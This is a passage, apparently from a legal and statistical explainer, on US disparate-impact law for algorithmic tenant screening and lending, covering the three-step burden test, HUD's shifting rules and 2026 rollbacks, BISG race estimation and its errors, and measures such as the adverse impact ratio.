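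The textual dispute is close. "Because of" ordinarily refers to a reason, but Kennedy's argument from the 1988 amendments is hard to dismiss, since Congress rejected a proposal to end impact liability for certain zoning decisions. Kennedy and two other members of the majority have since left the Court, so a future Court could reconsider the ruling, but for now it binds every lower court. In 2016 the trial court still ruled for Texas because the Dallas non-profit had not isolated a specific policy that caused the disparity.

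### Three steps and who must prove each

Suppose a landlord requires a screening score of at least 80, which 70 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants reach. Under HUD's 2013 regulation, a challenge proceeds in three steps.

**The challenger must prove a discriminatory effect.** The applicants must show that the practice "caused or predictably will cause" the harm. They would identify the score and its cut-off, show the gap in pass rates, and rule out other explanations, such as an agent who discouraged Black applicants before anyone calculated a score. The standard includes predictable harm, so applicants can challenge a practice before the harm occurs, and the results of running a model on past applications could be relevant evidence.

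**The defendant proves a justification.** The landlord must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Collecting rent is such an interest, but the landlord must still connect the score to it, for example with records showing that tenants who scored below 80 miss far more payments than other tenants. A vendor's assurance that the score is predictive would be weak evidence if the vendor had tested it on credit card debt rather than rent.

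**The challenger proves that an alternative exists.** Even if the score predicts missed rent, the applicants win by proving that another practice could serve the landlord's interest with a less discriminatory effect. They might show that counting housing vouchers as income would raise the Black pass rate to 62 percent without increasing missed rent.

Courts have disagreed about who bears the last burden, which concerns whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *Huntington*, the appeals court made the town prove that no such alternative would serve its purpose. The trial court in the Texas case put the same burden on the state agency, but the appeals court reversed because HUD's new regulation put it on the challenger. The law firm Nixon Peabody notes in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) that courts still differ on this step.

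Who carries the burden matters more for models than it did for zoning. Anyone can propose another site for an apartment building, but finding a better model generally requires the training data, the outcomes and a lot of computing, all of which the defendant or its vendor controls. A challenger who carries the burden must first get a court to order access. If the defendant carries it, it takes a risk by keeping no record of the models it considered.

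### How strict the causation requirement is

Since 2015, defendants have won many cases at the first step. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that courts applying robust causality leave out the history that explains why a policy harms one group more than another. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has been especially strict. According to the *Pro Bono Desk Manual*, a guide for volunteer lawyers, the court requires proof that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy made the minority group the dominant group among those affected.

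The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, took a broader view in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018). The park required every adult resident to prove legal status in the United States. About 36 percent of Latinos in Virginia were undocumented, compared with under 4 percent of other residents, so the rule was roughly ten times as likely to affect a Latino resident as a non-Latino one. The park had not caused this difference in legal status, but the court treated the statistics as enough to connect the policy with the disparity.

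A challenge to a tenant score could depend on which approach the court follows. Black applicants may have lower scores because of differences in debt, wages and family wealth that the landlord did not cause. A strict court could say that those differences caused the gap in approvals. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, the landlord turned them into a housing disparity by adopting the cut-off. This broader reading seems closer to *Griggs*, where the employer had not caused the unequal schooling that made its diploma requirement exclude Black workers.

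An auditor with access to a model can lower the cut-off or remove an input, rerun the same applications and count how many decisions change, which is impossible with a loan officer's judgment. This experiment can show how much the policy contributes to a gap between groups, but not whether a court will hold the defendant responsible for the gap that remains.

### HUD's competing rules

HUD has changed its position with each administration. According to HUD's January 2026 proposal, the 2013 regulation set out the three steps, the first Trump administration replaced that regulation in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2023.

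The 2020 version began with a proposal in August 2019 that offered defendants three ways to defend a model:

- They could list the model's inputs, show that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait, and show that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid objective.
- They could show that a recognised third party had produced the model, that this company and not the defendant had chosen the inputs and methods, and that the defendant used the model as intended.
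- They could have a neutral expert confirm that the model was statistically sound, was predictive and contained no close proxies.

These defences had serious weaknesses. A review of one input at a time would have missed complex proxies. The third-party defence would have protected a landlord who bought a harmful score, and an applicant who had never dealt with the vendor directly might have had trouble suing the vendor. But the proposal addressed a real problem for small landlords and lenders, who cannot inspect the models they buy and had no way to know what evidence would satisfy a court.

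HUD dropped all three from the final rule. It kept a broader defence for any policy meant to predict an outcome, whether or not a model made the prediction. A lender could use this defence by showing that the predicted outcome did not have a disparate impact on the protected class compared with similar people outside it. For instance, the lender might show that Black borrowers who received loans defaulted at least as often as similar white borrowers, which would suggest that it had not held Black borrowers to a stricter standard. This is a form of outcome test, which looks for discrimination in how accepted cases turn out. The defence would have failed if the challenger proved that a less discriminatory policy would produce the same outcome without materially greater cost.

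| Question | 2013 rule, restored in 2023 | 2020 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must the challenger establish at the start? | The practice caused or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect | The practice is arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary, and directly causes a significant disparity |
| How does the defendant justify it? | By proving it is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest | By producing evidence that it advances a valid interest |
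| What must an alternative do? | Serve the interest with a less discriminatory effect | Serve it equally well, without materially greater cost or burden |
| Is there a special defence for predictions? | No | Yes |

The 2020 rule would have made lawsuits over models very difficult. Applicants would have had to allege at the outset that a score was unnecessary, usually before they could see how it worked. The rule was due to take effect on 26 October (HUD, 2020), but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it the day before, and it never took effect. HUD (2023) rescinded it and reinstated the 2013 test from 1 May 2023.

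### What federal agencies have dropped

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to review their regulations and consider repealing those that impose such liability.

In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its impact regulation without replacing it. HUD argues that the regulation no longer reflects current case law. It also cites *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. The proposal drew more than 1,400 comments, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), an advocacy group. The coalition objected that HUD had not explained why it would also drop the wording that covers practices that perpetuate segregation.

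The proposal is not final. In August 2026, HUD (2026) reopened it to add a second set of changes, to its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money such as public housing authorities. Comments closed on 9 October, and HUD had issued no final rule by early December. Navigate (2026), a housing organisation, advised in August that existing regulations stay in effect unless HUD publishes a final rule, so the 2023 rule is still law. However, HUD has little interest in enforcing it. *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (National Apartment Association, 2026) reports that HUD has told its staff to prioritise intentional discrimination and has revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the Act.

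The CFPB went further by amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to remove the provisions that supported disparate-impact liability. The amendment took effect in July 2026. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported that the proposed version also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and changed the conditions for special credit programmes that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups. Twenty-one attorneys general had urged the CFPB not to proceed, arguing that the changes violated the law on agency rulemaking and would weaken protection for borrowers.

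Other agencies have made similar changes. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has repealed its fair lending rule, according to Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule*. That rule had required the two companies to certify that they complied with fair housing and fair lending law. They no longer have to certify this under the rule, but they must still obey the Fair Housing Act.

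### What statutes, courts and states still allow

Private parties, cities and states can still bring impact claims if HUD repeals its regulation, because the Supreme Court based its decision in *Inclusive Communities* on the Fair Housing Act itself, and an agency cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Court. *Loper Bright* also limits HUD's power to change this, since courts owe no deference to HUD's reading of the Act, whether old or new.

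If HUD removed the regulation, courts would have to decide when claims are viable without guidance from the agency, as Lehman (2026) writes in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. The Supreme Court described HUD's three steps in 2015 but did not rule on every detail of them, so appeals courts could again differ openly over who must prove a less discriminatory alternative. A national lender could then face different rules in different regions.

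Disparate-impact claims are less secure under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether that statute covers them. Lower courts have accepted such claims, including in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage Co.* Black homeowners in that case alleged that Emigrant, a New York bank, had targeted minority neighbourhoods with refinancing loans whose interest rate jumped to 18 percent after a late payment. A jury found the bank liable under the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and New York City law, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal, which left the ruling in force but set no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the verdict.

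The Regulation B change removes less protection from mortgage borrowers than from people seeking credit cards, car loans or other credit unrelated to housing, because a mortgage lender whose model has an unjustified impact can still face a claim under the Fair Housing Act. Lenders outside housing may also invoke a provision of the credit act that protects anyone who follows the Bureau's rules in good faith.

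Title VI gives applicants the least help. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private parties can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, and only agencies can enforce the regulations that prohibit discriminatory effects. If HUD deletes its version of those regulations, nobody will be able to use Title VI to challenge discriminatory effects in HUD's programmes.

State law is an independent source of protection. On 17 September 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued joint guidance, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office as *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that protections against unjustified disparate impacts remain enforceable. The guidance creates no new rights, but companies can use it to see which states are likely to investigate.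 *September White Paper* (2026), a summary for lenders from the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

HUD also tried to influence the states through funding. Its 2025 guidance attached new conditions to the money it gives state and local agencies to help them investigate housing complaints. According to a lawsuit that Orrick (2026) summarised, these conditions barred the agencies from pursuing impact claims and threatened those that enforced protections not on the federal list, such as source of income. The states argued that the Fair Housing Act sets minimum protections that states can exceed. In September 2026 the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Full Victory* that HUD had agreed not to impose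 the challenged conditions, and the states dropped the suit.

### The arguments over impact liability

Supporters of impact claims argue that a law limited to intent would miss much discrimination. People hide their motives or do not recognise their own prejudices, and Kennedy wrote that impact claims help expose both. The Legal Defense Fund adds, in its *LDF Comment on NPRM Rescinding HUD Disparate Impact Rule*, that Congress meant to guarantee access to housing and therefore prohibited practices that cause unjustified harm as well as open exclusion. The argument is especially strong for learned models. If a model infers a tenant's race from other data and rejects them, they lose the apartment just as they would if a landlord disliked their race, but there may be no intent to find.

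Opponents reply that impact liability encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. HUD makes this argument about Title VI in its August 2026 notice, though most of it would apply to housing law generally. It argues that an organisation that faces liability for unequal results has to monitor them by race, and can protect itself most easily by adjusting its decisions until the results are equal. HUD contends that this pressure conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, especially since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. It also objects to the cost of compliance and to racial categories that it considers arbitrary.

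The concern about racial balancing is reasonable, and models may make it more acute because a developer can set a different cut-off for each racial group in seconds. Doing so would expose the company to a disparate-treatment claim. *Inclusive Communities* decided what the Fair Housing Act means but did not finally resolve the constitutional question, so opponents may still raise it in a later case. The three steps reduce the pressure to balance results by race. A defendant does not need equal results if its practice is necessary and nobody can identify a less harmful one that works. It can also change an input for everyone without treating any applicant differently by race.

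HUD's 2013 rule required the challenger to prove that a practice caused a difference in outcomes between groups, and even then it let the defendant justify the practice. Some of the criticism describes a stricter law, as when HUD asserts in its January proposal that its rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes varied between groups. There is also little evidence of what disparate-impact enforcement costs. HUD reported 585 closed Title VI investigations and reviews from 2023 to 2025, but it does not track how many concerned only disparate impact and could not estimate the cost of enforcement in that area.

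## Working out who belongs to which group

To measure a disparity, an auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to, but often nobody has recorded that information. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity. For most other credit, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask. Landlords seldom collect the information, so an auditor of a tenant-screening model usually starts without it.

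Lenders outside the mortgage market may ask applicants to volunteer demographic data, but only to check compliance. Black and colleagues found lenders wary of collecting this data. They suggest that the law may be part of the reason, since a lender that collects it must then test for discrimination.

Self-reported race is the benchmark for every other method, but some applicants decline to answer. It also records how people identify themselves, which may differ from how a landlord or loan officer sees them.

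### Estimating race from a name and an address

Analysts who lacked self-reported race used to estimate it from either surnames or addresses. They looked up surnames in a Census Bureau list that gives the racial make-up of people with each listed name. On the 2000 list, 73 percent of people named Smith are white. Analysts who used addresses assigned each applicant the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, which is informative only to the extent that housing is racially segregated.

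Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s, combines the two:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in area g. The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups. Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B, and that a census tract holds 0.02 percent of all A members and 0.005 percent of all B members. For a person with that surname in that tract, the probability of belonging to group A is

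(0.5 × 0.0002) / (0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.00005) = 80%

The tract need not be mostly A. If A is Black and B is white, the tract has more white residents than Black ones, because the country has more than five times as many white adults as Black adults. The estimate is still 80 percent because a surname whose holders are half Black is far more common among Black Americans than among white Americans.

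The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) tested the three methods on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. The table gives the correlation between each method's probabilities and the reported group, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Hispanic | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | American Indian or Alaska Native |
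| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Geography only | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| BISG | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

BISG helps most with Black and white applicants, who share many surnames. For Hispanic and Asian applicants it adds little to what the surname alone shows, and for Native Americans all three methods are nearly useless. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, also found that BISG predicted reported race best in mortgage data.

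The test also exposed weaknesses. The CFPB had to drop 12 percent of its original sample, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. BISG also overestimated the Black share of applicants, at 7.5 percent compared with a reported 6.2 percent, probably because it treats applicants as typical residents of their neighbourhoods, and Black residents were less likely to apply for mortgages.

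BISG also assumes that surname and location are independent within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives with the same name live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Greengard and Gelman that uses voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place. Another variant, BIFSG, adds the first name. If the person in the example has a first name three times as common in group A as in group B, the probability that they belong to group A rises from 80 to 92 percent.

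These variants don't cover most of the other traits that the Fair Housing Act protects. The CFPB estimates sex from first names, but names and addresses are almost useless for inferring disability, the subject of more than half of fair housing complaints. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly tested credit models for race and sex and had little interest in developing tests for other groups, because regulators seemed satisfied.

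### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

An auditor can turn the probabilities into labels, for example by counting everyone above 80 percent as a member of the group, or can count each person fractionally. *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a critique by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, gives the example of a Ms. Smith in Washington, D.C., who counts as 74.7 percent of a white borrower and 20.4 percent of a Black one.

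Using a cut-off to label people by group misses many members of the group. In the CFPB's sample, an 80 percent cut-off labelled 8,314 applicants Hispanic, 25 percent fewer than the 11,073 who had reported being Hispanic. The 25 percent gap understates the errors, because 1,084 of those labelled Hispanic were not.

Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 72 percent of white applicants, a gap of 12 points. Of those the auditor labels Black, 20 percent are white, and of those labelled white, 5 percent are Black. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the auditor measures

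labelled Black: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 72% = 62.4%

labelled white: 0.95 × 72% + 0.05 × 60% = 71.4%

The measured gap is 9 points. With two groups, the measured gap is always smaller than the true gap by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates, here a quarter. An auditor who knew those rates could divide 9 by 0.75 to recover the true gap of 12 points.

The correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions, and with labels based on addresses they usually are. The Black applicants whom the method labels white tend to live in mostly white areas, where incomes are often higher. The white applicants it labels Black tend to live in mostly Black areas, where incomes are often lower. The table keeps the true approval rates and the error rates the same but lets approval vary in this way:

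| Label | True race | Applicants | Approval rate if errors are unrelated | Approval rate if errors are related |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | 800 | 60% | 55% |
| Black | White | 200 | 72% | 58% |
| White | White | 7,600 | 72% | 72.4% |
| White | Black | 400 | 60% | 70% |
| Measured gap | | | 9 points | 17 points |

The lender still approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 72 percent of white applicants, but the auditor now reports a gap of 17 points instead of 12. Even mostly accurate labels can therefore produce an inaccurate gap. The auditor also has to know how often the lender approved the mislabeled applicants, which requires knowing their true race.

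### The direction of the error in real data

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each way of using the probabilities overstates a gap. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood that is 70 percent group A and nobody in a poor one that is 70 percent group B. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but an auditor who assigns every resident to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure a gap of 100.

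They then used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. The public file has no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone and compared the resulting gaps with the true ones. Labelling overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a stricter cut-off overstated them more. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 percent also increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5 to 63 percent. The CFPB had warned that cut-offs might make gaps look smaller, but in these data they made gaps look larger.

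Fractional counting understated the same gaps. It gives everyone in a tract the same racial probabilities, so it measures only differences between tracts. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the method missed that part of the gap. An auditor with good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere can treat the fractional estimate as a minimum. The estimate would be too high where lenders favoured Black applicants over their white neighbours.

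Fractional counting can in principle give the exact gap for a learned model. The model gives two applicants with identical features the same score whatever their race, so the estimate would be correct if the racial probabilities were based on all the model's features. BISG uses only surname and address, and the model probably also uses income and debt. To calculate probabilities from all the features, the auditor would need other data that record race alongside them. Mortgage records contain race and some of the features, but no such file exists for tenants.

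In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) examined a more common kind of audit, which uses regression to compare groups after accounting for other factors. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then used BIFSG to label each voter with their most probable group.

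Of the 379,681 voters labelled Black, 82,036 were white. Of the 1,307,952 labelled white, 140,072 were Black, almost a third of all the Black voters. When voters were grouped by reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. Mislabelling alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, close to the $1.80 from the simple arithmetic above. But when Xin and colleagues ran the regression on the actual premiums, the gap was $3.42, because the errors were related to prices.

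With controls for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. The estimates overstated the gap in this case, but without controls they understated the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters.

The design probably makes the problem look worse than it would be in many audits. The premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, and controlling for age and sex barely changes the gap between Black and white voters. Nearly all of that gap therefore comes from where people live, which also determines many of the labels. But home valuation has much the same structure, since location strongly affects both the owner's estimated race and the price of the house. When an auditor uses BISG to test an AVM, the labeling errors are therefore likely to be related to home value.

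### Bounds when race is unobserved

An auditor may have one file with names, addresses and decisions, and another with names, addresses and race, but no file with both race and decisions. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) showed that many different racial gaps in decisions are consistent with the two files unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decisions. More data of the same kind cannot settle which gap is correct, so any single figure depends on an assumption that the auditor cannot check.

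What the auditor can calculate is the range of possible gaps. If a share p of the applicants in an area are Black and the lender approves a share y of all applicants there, the share who are both Black and approved must lie between

max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y)

Suppose an area has 100 applicants, 50 Black and 50 white, and 70 are approved. At most 50 of those approved are white, so between 20 and 50 are Black, and the Black approval rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. If 95 of the applicants were Black, between 65 and 70 of them would have been approved, a range of only 68 to 74 percent. Adding up the limits across areas gives bounds on the overall gap, and these bounds are narrowest where segregation is greatest.

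Kallus and colleagues estimated race in 14,903 mortgage applications from the applicant's county, income or both. The resulting ranges for the racial gap all contained the true value, but they also contained zero, so an auditor could not have told whether a disparity existed. In a second study of warfarin dosing, genetic data predicted race well enough to show that a dosing algorithm was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients.

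The mortgage result is a hard test of the approach, because county predicts race much less accurately than surname and city block together. BISG should give narrower bounds, but Kallus and colleagues could not measure them because they had no surnames. Bounds are most useful in a dispute, since a range that excludes zero establishes a disparity without any assumption about how errors in inferring race relate to the decisions.

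### Ally and the standing of BISG

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, a large car lender, over discriminatory loan pricing, including $80 million for borrowers. Ally's files did not record race, so the CFPB used BISG to support its case. By 2016, similar actions had followed against Fifth Third Bank and the finance arms of Honda and Toyota.

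The CFPB published its method and code in 2014. It said that lenders did not have to use BISG and that an analysis based on estimated race was only one factor in its reviews. The paper still did much to make the method standard. Black and colleagues found that it tacitly gave many companies a way to test for discrimination without asking customers about race.

The industry objected strongly. A study commissioned by AFSA, the lenders' association, found significant bias and high error rates in the method, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (2014). Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science". The critics argued that such estimates exaggerated disparities and were too unreliable to support large payments.

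The charge that the CFPB exaggerated gaps is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues say the AFSA study gave each borrower a single label, whereas the CFPB used the probabilities directly, and using them directly understated gaps in the mortgage data. Car loans may follow a different pattern, so this doesn't settle what happened at Ally. The objection about errors in classifying individuals is stronger when a regulator must choose which borrowers to compensate, because errors that partly cancel out in a total can still lead it to pay the wrong people.

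Regulators have accepted BISG mainly for estimating disparities across a whole portfolio. The federal banking agencies' examination procedures allow stand-ins for race where direct evidence is unavailable, but a lender may not use the estimates to decide on applications. The CFPB now has less reason to make such estimates because it has removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

Insurance regulators have become more interested in methods for inferring group membership. Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers would require BIFSG in annual tests, and a large enough disparity would trigger a closer look at individual inputs. New York's 2024 guidance lets insurers infer group membership by accepted statistical methods but does not prescribe one. Xin and colleagues advise treating results based on inferred membership as a diagnostic, because label errors can hide a real disparity or create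 a false one. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the tests without disclosing it to the insurer.

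## Measuring the disparity in a model's decisions

Once an auditor knows or has estimated each applicant's group, they can measure how much the model's decisions differ between groups. Suppose a lender's model approved 1,200 of 2,000 Black applicants (60 percent) and 5,760 of 8,000 white applicants (72 percent), and the group labels are correct. A challenger in a disparate impact case must show that this gap is large enough to count as a discriminatory effect, but neither the Fair Housing Act nor HUD's 2013 regulation sets a numerical threshold. Courts and lenders have borrowed several measures, mostly from jury and employment cases, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions.

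### Standard deviations

The best-known significance test in discrimination law comes from a jury case, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). A man convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, challenged the grand jury that had indicted him. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. If officials had drawn names at random, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned, they should have summoned about 688. The standard deviation measures how far a random draw usually strays from the expected number:

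√[n × p × (1 − p)] = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 people was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random. Chance alone produces a difference of two standard deviations or more about 5 percent of the time, and three or more about 0.3 percent of the time.

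A lender's file contains two groups of applicants, so the usual version of the test compares their approval rates:

z = (72% − 60%) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/2,000 + 1/8,000)]

Here p is the overall approval rate, 69.6 percent, and z, the gap in standard deviations, is 10.4. The jury formula would give only 5.8 for the same decisions, because it assumes the people selected are a tiny part of the population. That was true of 870 jurors in a county of about 180,000, but this lender approved 70 percent of its pool.

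Now suppose a small branch approves 24 of 40 Black applicants and 115 of 160 white applicants. The approval rates, 60 and 71.9 percent, are almost the same as before, but the gap is only 1.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

### Approval ratios and denial ratios

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For this lender, it is 60/72, or 0.83. Coots and colleagues describe the AIR as the most common way to assess the fairness of algorithmic lending.

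The usual benchmark for the ratio, the four-fifths rule, comes from employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The lender passes, though it would have failed if it had approved 50 fewer Black applicants. Even in employment, passing was never a complete defence, because under the guidelines a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small.

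The EEOC's disparate impact guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that its Office of Legal Counsel had found them unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) also argued that challengers must meet the robust causality requirement from the first pleading onward. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the opinion does not have the force of law, and L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, noted that the guidelines were still in place. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that in October the EEOC sent its plan to withdraw them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC expected to act in November, effective January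 2027, and said that other agencies could continue applying the guidelines in their own way. Withdrawal would not change the Fair Housing Act. Lenders and housing experts have only used the guidelines' four-fifths rule by analogy, so they would lose a familiar benchmark but no legal requirement.

The disparity looks larger when the same decisions are compared by denial rates instead of approval rates. The lender denied 40 percent of Black applicants and 28 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 1.43. Researchers who work with mortgage records often report disparities this way.

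The choice between the two ratios matters most when a rule rejects few people. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2020), a suit over a product that screens tenants for criminal records, the evidence showed that 10.6 percent of Black Americans are jailed or imprisoned at some point in their lives, more than four times the white rate. If a landlord turned away everyone with such a history, the denial ratio would be above 4, but the adverse impact ratio would be about 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

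Courts in housing cases have often counted the people a rule harms. In *Huntington*, the court compared the shares of families who needed subsidised housing, 24 percent of Black families and 7 percent of all families. If it had compared the shares who did not need it, 76 and 93 percent, the ratio would have been 0.82 and the town would have passed the four-fifths rule. An auditor who reports only the adverse impact ratio can therefore miss a disparity that a court has found sufficient.

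The denial ratio can also mislead. A lender that rejects two in a thousand Black applicants and one in a thousand white applicants has a ratio of 2, although the difference affects only one in a thousand Black applicants. Reporting both ratios alongside the underlying rates avoids most of these problems.

### Scores, prices and marginal effects

Approval rates depend on the cut-off, so lenders also compare the scores themselves. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the lender's model gives white applicants an average of 80.8 and Black applicants 77.5, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off of 75 then produces approval rates of about 72 and 60 percent. The standardised mean difference is

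(80.8 − 77.5) / 10 = 0.33

or a third of a standard deviation. In this formula the standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary. It does not shrink as the number of applicants grows, so the result says nothing about chance. Psychologists often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, but that convention has no legal force.

The standardised difference is also useful for prices. If Black borrowers pay an average interest rate of 7.4 percent and white borrowers 7.1 percent, and rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standardised difference is 0.25. Coots and colleagues note that people also apply the adverse impact ratio to interest rates. Here the ratio would be 1.04, which looks negligible mainly because both averages include the basic cost of money that every borrower pays. But on a $300,000 mortgage, the 0.3-point gap adds about $900 in interest in the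 first year.

A marginal effect is the change in the probability of approval that a regression associates with belonging to a group. In a logistic regression on the lender's file, the coefficient for Black applicants is −0.54, which most judges would find hard to interpret. The corresponding marginal effect is a drop of 12 percentage points in the probability of approval, the same as the raw gap. The marginal effect and the raw gap differ only when the regression also controls for risk, which is the next stage of an audit.

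| Measure | 10,000 applicants | 200 applicants | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation test | 10.4 | 1.5 | Jury and employment cases |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.83 | Employment guidelines |
| Denial ratio | 1.43 | 1.42 | Mortgage research |
| Marginal effect, no controls | 12 points | 12 points | Regression analysis |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.33 | Depends on the branch's scores | General statistics |

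### Statistical and practical significance

Of the measures calculated for both files, only the standard deviation test differs clearly between them. It measures statistical significance, or whether chance could plausibly explain a gap. The others describe the gap's size, which helps in judging practical significance, or whether the gap matters to the people affected. If the lender had approved Black applicants at the white rate, 240 more of them would have received loans.

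A result of 1.5 standard deviations doesn't show that the small branch treats the groups equally. With approval rates like these and the same mix of applicants, the branch would need about 370 applications before the gap reached two standard deviations. A small landlord could therefore have a severe disparity and still pass a significance test for years. A confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, shows how much less precise the branch's estimate is. The 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 14 points for the large file, but for the branch it runs from 5 points in favour of Black applicants to 29 points against them.

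Some courts have nonetheless treated the test as decisive. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), a Louisiana jury case, a federal appeals court expected 27 Black jurors out of 192 and found 17. Although this was a shortfall of 37 percent, the court held that it was not suspect, because by its calculation the difference was two standard deviations and the Supreme Court had required more than "two or three".

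Housing courts have been less willing to rely on a single number. CoreLogic argued that any disparate impact was insubstantial because fewer than 7 percent of Connecticut rental applicants had a disqualifying record. The court rejected a fixed minimum and followed a "case-by-case approach" from earlier employment decisions, in which judges consider the statistics together with the surrounding facts. It also cited a Boston case in which another court found disparate impact even though the rule affected less than 1 percent of people.

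Under this approach, a lender cannot know in advance whether an adverse impact ratio of 0.83 is safe. But a fixed threshold would have a serious drawback when a company can adjust its model freely, because the company could aim for 0.81 and make no further effort to reduce the disparity.

### Choosing the comparison population

The calculations so far include every applicant. A court might instead consider only qualified applicants, or compare the lender's borrowers with the population of its lending area. Suppose 1,500 of the Black applicants and 6,700 of the white applicants meet the lender's minimum income, and the lender approved only applicants who meet it. Suppose also that 30 percent of people in its lending area are Black.

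| Comparison population | Result | Standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 60% of Black and 72% of white applicants approved | 10.4 |
| Applicants above the minimum income | 80% and 86% approved | 5.8 |
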